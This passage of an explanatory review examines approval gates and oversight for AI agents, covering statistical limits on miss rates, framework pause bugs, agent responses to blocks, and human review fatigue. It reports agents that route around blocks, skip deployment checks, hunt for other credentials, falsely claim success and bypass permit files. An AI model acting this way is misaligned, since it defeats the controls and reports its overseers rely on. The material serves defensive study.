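Developers often report that a gate missed nothing in a test, but this is weak evidence of reliability if the test contained few bad actions. If a gate's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of 30 independent bad actions is (1 − p)^30, which is about 4% for a miss rate of 10%. After no misses in 30, the usual 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of bad actions tested, so a gate would have to catch about 300 in a row to support a claim that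 its miss rate is below 1%.

Reported false-block rates need the same caution. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its gate blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration. With only 50 trials, the true rate could be almost 6%, or nearly three false blocks on average in a run with 49 good actions. In its maximum-security configuration, the gate blocked 18 of the 50. A false-block rate from one configuration therefore can't be paired with a miss rate from another.

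In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate and passenger gate both had a precision of 100%, but the first figure is based on 161 blocks and the second on only nine. If every block were independent, the true precision could be as low as 98% for the cancellation gate and 72% for the passenger gate. The blocks were not independent, because the agent attempted the same 50 jobs repeatedly, and ten blocks of the same mistake in the same job are closer to one observation than to ten. Both lower bounds are therefore too high.

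## Does a block hold, and what does the agent do next?

All of these error rates apply only if a blocked action stays blocked. Whether it does depends on the software that carries out the agent's calls. That software may let one action through while a person is still deciding about another. What the agent does after a successful block depends largely on the model. The agent may correct its plan, ask the user, repeat the call, give up or look for another way to perform the action.

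### Complete mediation

A gate provides complete mediation if every effect has to pass through it. An effect is a change outside the agent's own software, such as a payment or a sent email. If the shop's gate covers initiate_refund but not a second tool, add_store_credit, the agent can respond to a blocked refund by issuing store credit instead.

A block can also fail because of timing. Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop, and many frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks to see whether anything could take effect during such a pause, or after a rejection or cancellation. None of the six passed every test. The test programs contained no language model, so the results depended only on the frameworks.

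CrewAI has no approval step before an action, only a review afterwards. In the other five frameworks (LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK), the pause stops only the branch of work that needs approval. Suppose the refund agent proposes two actions at once: a $900 refund that needs approval, and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The refund waits, but the email goes out, and the manager cannot recall the email if they then reject the refund. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 effects scheduled for the same step as the pause took place during the pause. None of the 694 effects scheduled behind the approval or for later steps did. In all six frameworks, a tool could also complete its action after the run was reported as cancelled.

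Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they had triggered the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

This figure probably overstates the problem because of how the test was set up. The models had proposed one consequential action together with harmless lookups, and the test program ran that action during the pause instead of making it wait for approval. If a developer attached the approval to the consequential action, presumably only the lookups would run early. The serious case is two consequential actions proposed together, which was rare in ordinary benchmark runs of simulated customer service jobs. GPT-4o combined several changes in 9 of the 52 turns that included an action needing approval, and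 Claude never did. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs made up of two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

### The repair and its proof

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must consult before it acts. The tool submits the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. It goes ahead only if SoundGate answers "release". SoundGate enforces four rules:

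1. An action that needs approval waits until someone decides.
2. A rejected action stays rejected if the agent submits it again.
3. No action gets a release twice.
4. Nothing gets a release after the run is cancelled.

Lookups don't go through the gate, so they can continue during a pause. When Khan sent the consequential actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect early. The check added about a millisecond per change.

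All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate. Normally a developer has to wrap each tool in code that calls the gate, and any tool left unwrapped acts unchecked. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the payment system. Tools that change files on the same machine need separate restrictions.

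Khan formally verified a model of SoundGate's decision logic, proving that its safety rules hold for any number of runs and actions. An automated search through 74.8 million states of a small version of the model found no violation. In tests, the actual code and the model gave the same results over 12 million random operations. This is strong evidence for a small program, but it isn't a proof of the complete software. The work also exposed two bugs. In one, an agent could get a waiting action released by resubmitting it with the approval requirement switched off, and a later approval of the original would release it again.

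### When the gate itself breaks

A gate that fails open lets calls through when it breaks, and one that fails closed blocks them. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, but SoundGate fails closed, so a tool that can't reach it doesn't act.

A gate can also fail open without crashing. Suppose a rule blocks refunds to frozen accounts, but the account record doesn't load. A poorly written program may treat "frozen" as false and allow the payment. *LEANGUARD* treats the failed lookup as an error and blocks the call. A hallucinated plan can cause this kind of failed lookup by inventing an account number.

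Failing closed also has drawbacks. The shop can't pay any refunds while the gate is down, and each refund has to wait if the manager who approves them is on holiday. Khan tested a small addition that automatically rejects a waiting action after a deadline, so that somebody at least learns it did not happen. A shop might reasonably fail closed for payments and deletions and fail open for changes it can easily undo.

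### What agents do after a block

In job 39 of the airline experiment, the agent kept triggering the same gate instead of finding a permitted plan. It failed all five attempts, so the gate prevented wrong changes but did not lead the agent to a correct one. Reddy and colleagues had chosen the gates using gpt-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 did worse in three jobs, which they take as a sign that a set of gates tuned on one model may block too much on another.

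*MENTOR* (2026), which presents a rival gate, calls this kind of looping "stalling" and reports that it was the most common failure of the other systems it tested. In one example, an agent searching for flights was blocked repeatedly and reached its limit of 45 tool calls. Another system did explain its blocks, but its judge model had no record of earlier blocks, so an agent that repeated a call often got the same explanation.

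Explaining refusals seems to help. *LEANGUARD* compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, using five Qwen models on simulated customer service jobs. The models made 983 blocked calls with bare refusals and 719 with explained ones. The share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because the policy forbade some of the actions outright. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained ones, though the difference between the last two may be due to chance.

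*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a larger effect, in a test of one model on 70 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions. After a block, the agent still completed the user's task in 50% of cases when it was given a specific reason, and in 32.5% when it was told only that the call was denied. No attack succeeded with either message.

A stated reason helps an agent most when it includes the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) studied tool errors rather than gate blocks. When agents lacked a permission and the message stated only the cause, they ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. A weak model can fail to use even precise information. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*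 (2026), one model sent the same faulty call four times even though the refusal listed the missing fields.

*MENTOR* goes further and suggests an exact call that the gate would allow. *LEANGUARD* searched for such corrections after the runs ended. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls blocked because of a wrong argument, and the correction was usually to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, but in 22 cases the agent later made the corrected call on its own, and it completed the task in 16 of them.

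When an agent has invented a fact, a refusal that lists the valid options could make matters worse. Suppose the agent invents order 7315, and the refusal lists the customer's orders as 7351 and 7420. The agent can pick one and pass every check, although the customer still hasn't said which order the refund is for. A better message would tell the agent to ask the customer. None of these studies measured how often agents use a refusal to make a guess that passes the checks.

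### Looking for another route

Agents do not always treat a refusal as final. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) recorded what agents did after 484 notices that a tool had failed. They switched to a suggested substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, retried 14.0% of the time, and made no further calls 3.9% of the time. Developers want this persistence when a search service is down, but it is a problem when the obstacle is a rule.

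Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which a safety check stopped a software deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another case, the agent met a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions that Claude had taken in evaluations and internal use. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

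The gate also has to judge the new route, which its rules may not cover. Claude Code's judge returns each denial with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar design that permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history once the agent has used up its retries. JevAct, by contrast, lets the next proposal run unchecked once the revision budget is used up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response for models that try to break out of a test environment: the software blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

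### False reports of success

An agent that gives up may still report that it succeeded. If the refund agent writes "Your money is on its way" as its final reply, it makes no tool call, so a gate on actions has nothing to check. In *LEANGUARD*'s security tests, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs with the gate and 41.0% without it.

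*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) uses a gate to control when a job can be marked as done. A language model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a check that software can run. As the agent works through the steps, the software runs each check and records the result. It marks the job as done only if every check on the way has run and passed. If a check keeps failing, the job stops and the record shows why.

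Deng proves that, under three assumptions, this system never reports a false success. Let gₛ be the condition that step s should establish, and G the goal.

1. The checks are sound: if the check for step s passes, gₛ is true.
2. The software cannot reach "done" unless every check on the path has run and passed.
3. The plan covers the goal: if g₁, g₂, …, gₙ are all true, so is G.

If the software reports "done", every check has passed, so every condition is true and the goal is met. The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs to show. Suppose the goal is to refund the customer and confirm it by email. A check that counts a "submitted" refund as "paid" violates the first assumption, and a plan with no check for the email violates the third. In both cases the agent can report a false success while still following the "done" rule.

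The third assumption failed in Deng's early tests, because a language model writes the plan. A weak model turned a request for a file named hello.py into checks for hellopy.py. In another case, a model reduced a list of several kinds of unsafe file path to a single check that the program could raise an error. Deng added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work begins.

The main experiment compared Autopilot with Reflexion and StateFlow on 70 programming tasks, using three models and five attempts each. Reflexion has an agent review its mistakes and try again. Like Autopilot, StateFlow divides the work into steps, but it doesn't require a passed check before "done".

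| System | Correct, reported done | Wrong, reported done | Correct, not reported done | Stopped without claiming success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

Deng's table lists 85 correct results for Autopilot, but the paper's percentages and the total of 1,050 runs fit only 80. False successes made up 0.95% of Autopilot's runs, 8.10% of Reflexion's and 25.05% of StateFlow's. As a share of the runs each system reported as successful, they made up about 11%, 48% and 47%. Autopilot's reports of success were therefore much more trustworthy than the other two systems', but still far from guaranteed to be true.

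Autopilot's rate was also low largely because many runs stopped before the agent had done any work. The audit rejected the plan at that stage in 866 of the 928 stopped runs. In 750 runs on 50 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, Autopilot fixed none of them, and all five of its reports of success were wrong. On the 20 smaller tasks, the difference between Autopilot and StateFlow could be due to chance. The experiment supports requiring a passed check before an agent reports "done", but the audit as built would be too strict for most users.

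### People as the last gate

A person has to deal with each stopped run, and many systems also ask a person for approval before every risky action. A manager may know things that aren't recorded anywhere, such as what "clean up the customer list" was supposed to mean, but approval only works as a gate if people read what they approve.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated judge's rate stayed flat. Anthropic makes that judge, but other evidence also suggests that people are unreliable reviewers. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up accepted 96 of the 238 (40%)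 that went beyond the task. In the study's first sample, permission rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. This is a warning for any scheme that relies on people to write good checklists, although only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

Part of the problem is that approval requests often show people too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in practice show one line of raw command text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

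Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do object when they have something to read. A manager who sees initiate_refund(7315, $40) can't tell whether the customer supplied the order number or the model made it up. Adding "order number: not given by the customer" would tell the manager it was made up, and the Instruction Completion Protocol already records that information. Nobody has yet tested whether showing it changes what people approve.

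### A merge gate in daily use

Programmer Christopher Meiklejohn used AI agents to build Zabriskie, an app for following live concerts with friends, and has described the drawbacks of a strict gate in practice. The gate checked finished code before it was merged into the main version, rather than checking tool calls. Each change needed a permit file that declared which parts of the program the change could touch and how risky it was. Riskier changes also needed a proof file with fresh test results. Automated checks blocked the merge if anything was missing.

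*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes nine times that agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it. Part of the enforcement was a script that each agent had to install for itself, which is the opposite of complete mediation. After one repair, no one could upload code. Each attempt rewrote the proof file, and the gate then rejected the upload because a file had changed.

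When the agents finally complied, a faulty change passed every check and left the app blank during a concert. The tests had covered the loading screen, which worked, but not the page after it, which crashed. In Deng's terms, the checks were unsound. A correction would have taken about ten minutes to pass the gate, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and restored the earlier version directly at the hosting company.

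A week later, Meiklejohn's *The Tax on the Happy Path* (2026) reported that the gate had blocked four changes in the last 100 automated check runs, and that the ordinary tests had also failed on all four. Every update to the main version invalidated the proof files of unfinished changes, so the agents had to rerun the full tests, up to five or six times for one change in a busy week. Because this extra testing grew with the amount of work and the gate caught nothing the ordinary tests missed, Meiklejohn removed it.

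The data cover one project for about a week, and Meiklejohn still thinks agents should declare the scope of a change in advance. The count also leaves out any deterrent effect. The gate never blocked a change for exceeding its declared scope, perhaps because the agents stayed within that scope or because they wrote their own permits and could declare whatever the change required.
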